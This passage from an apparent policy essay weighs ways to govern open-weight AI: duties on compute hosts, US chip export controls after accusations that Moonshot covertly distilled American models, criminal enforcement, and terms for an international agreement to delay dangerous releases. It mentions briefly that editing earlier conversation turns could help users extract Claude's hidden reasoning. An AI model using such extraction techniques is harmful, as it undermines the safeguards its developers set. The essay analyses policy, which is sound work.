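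Duties on hosts have gaps too. A company that runs a model for its customers can see their requests, but one that just rents out chips may know only that the chips are in use. Requiring it to inspect its customers' work would reduce the privacy that leads hospitals and security teams to choose open models. Attackers could also avoid the rule by renting chips in a country without it, stealing computing power, or running a smaller model on their own hardware.

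Governments can also restrict chips to slow the development of future models. The United States turned to this approach after its threats of July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Uren thought it almost certain that Chinese companies would be added to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

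*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put none of them on the list in response. Instead, it was banning government purchases of Chinese models and supporting American open-weight developers. AI companies were also protecting their own models. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation because such edits could help them extract Claude's reasoning.

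Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not have stopped Americans from downloading its Kimi model, because the list restricts only exports to a company. The listing would have made it harder for Moonshot to get chips for its next model.

In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that Chinese developers faced a clampdown by American AI companies as well as the new rule.

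Slower releases would give defenders more time to repair their systems. But the rule would delay a model that sorts hospital letters as much as one that writes exploits, and it would not affect models already in circulation.

### Against the user

Hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are crimes whether or not the criminal uses AI. Enforcing those laws doesn't restrict honest users, and it works equally well for open and closed models. Enforcement is a reasonable main defence where the police can usually find the offender and the harm, however serious, is limited. For example, a pupil who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate is often easy to identify.

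Criminal law works less well against hackers in countries that won't extradite them, and prosecution comes too late to contain an epidemic. Investigators may not be able to tell which model a criminal used, but a law that punishes the attack itself doesn't require them to. A ban on possessing particular weights would be harder to enforce, since the police would have to search private computers for files that most people had downloaded for lawful reasons.

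Governments have more control over their own staff's use of AI models than over the public's. Banning government purchases of Chinese models can make an agency less dependent on a foreign supplier, but it doesn't affect criminals' access to those models.

### How far one country's rules reach

The effect of a national rule depends on how the country's developers compare with those elsewhere. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one in early December. If China alone had kept its best models closed, people without access to closed models would have been using models about three months behind. Older Chinese models would still have been available, and developers elsewhere might have sped up in response.

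American restrictions on open releases would have had a much smaller effect on what people could download, for the reasons given earlier about futility. Just Security and Hedlin both expect that such restrictions would leave more of the world using Chinese models.

The EU has fewer leading developers but a large market. A developer normally publishes a single set of weights, so if it tests and improves a model to satisfy the AI Act, users everywhere benefit. A developer can also exclude the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives no rights to people or companies based there, though they can still use products built on the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product there takes on the developer's duties. The licence doesn't physically prevent people in the EU from downloading a copy, so the exclusion mostly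 affects people and companies that intend to comply with it.

### What an international rule would have to cover

An agreement to delay dangerous releases would have to include at least the United States and China, since they have the leading open-weight developers. It would also have to let other countries join as their developers caught up, or a company could move to a country without the rule.

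The countries would need a shared definition of a dangerous model. The EU counts training operations and the Chinese draft counts parameters, so a model could exceed one threshold but not the other. Both numbers are easy to check, but neither measures danger. Shared tests of what a modified model can do in hacking or biology would be better, with size used only to decide which models to test. Governments would have to update the tests, as MOFCOM plans to update its export list by removing outdated technologies.

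Publication is easier to monitor than most things an arms agreement covers, because a country can't secretly publish a powerful model for the whole world, even if it trained the model in secret. But other countries would detect a violation only after people had copied the weights, and a government could blame a deliberate release on a leak. An agreement on open weights would therefore have to set security standards for unpublished weights and require notice before a release, with enough time for another country's experts to test the model.

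It would also need a way to end each delay. Countries without leading developers have little reason to support a rule that keeps them dependent on American or Chinese companies indefinitely. They would have more reason to join if they got supervised access during the wait, help repairing their own systems, and a promise that the weights would become public once defences reached an agreed standard.

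AsiaOne reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. Either government could use the channel to warn the other that a dangerous model had leaked, but neither has agreed to delay a release.
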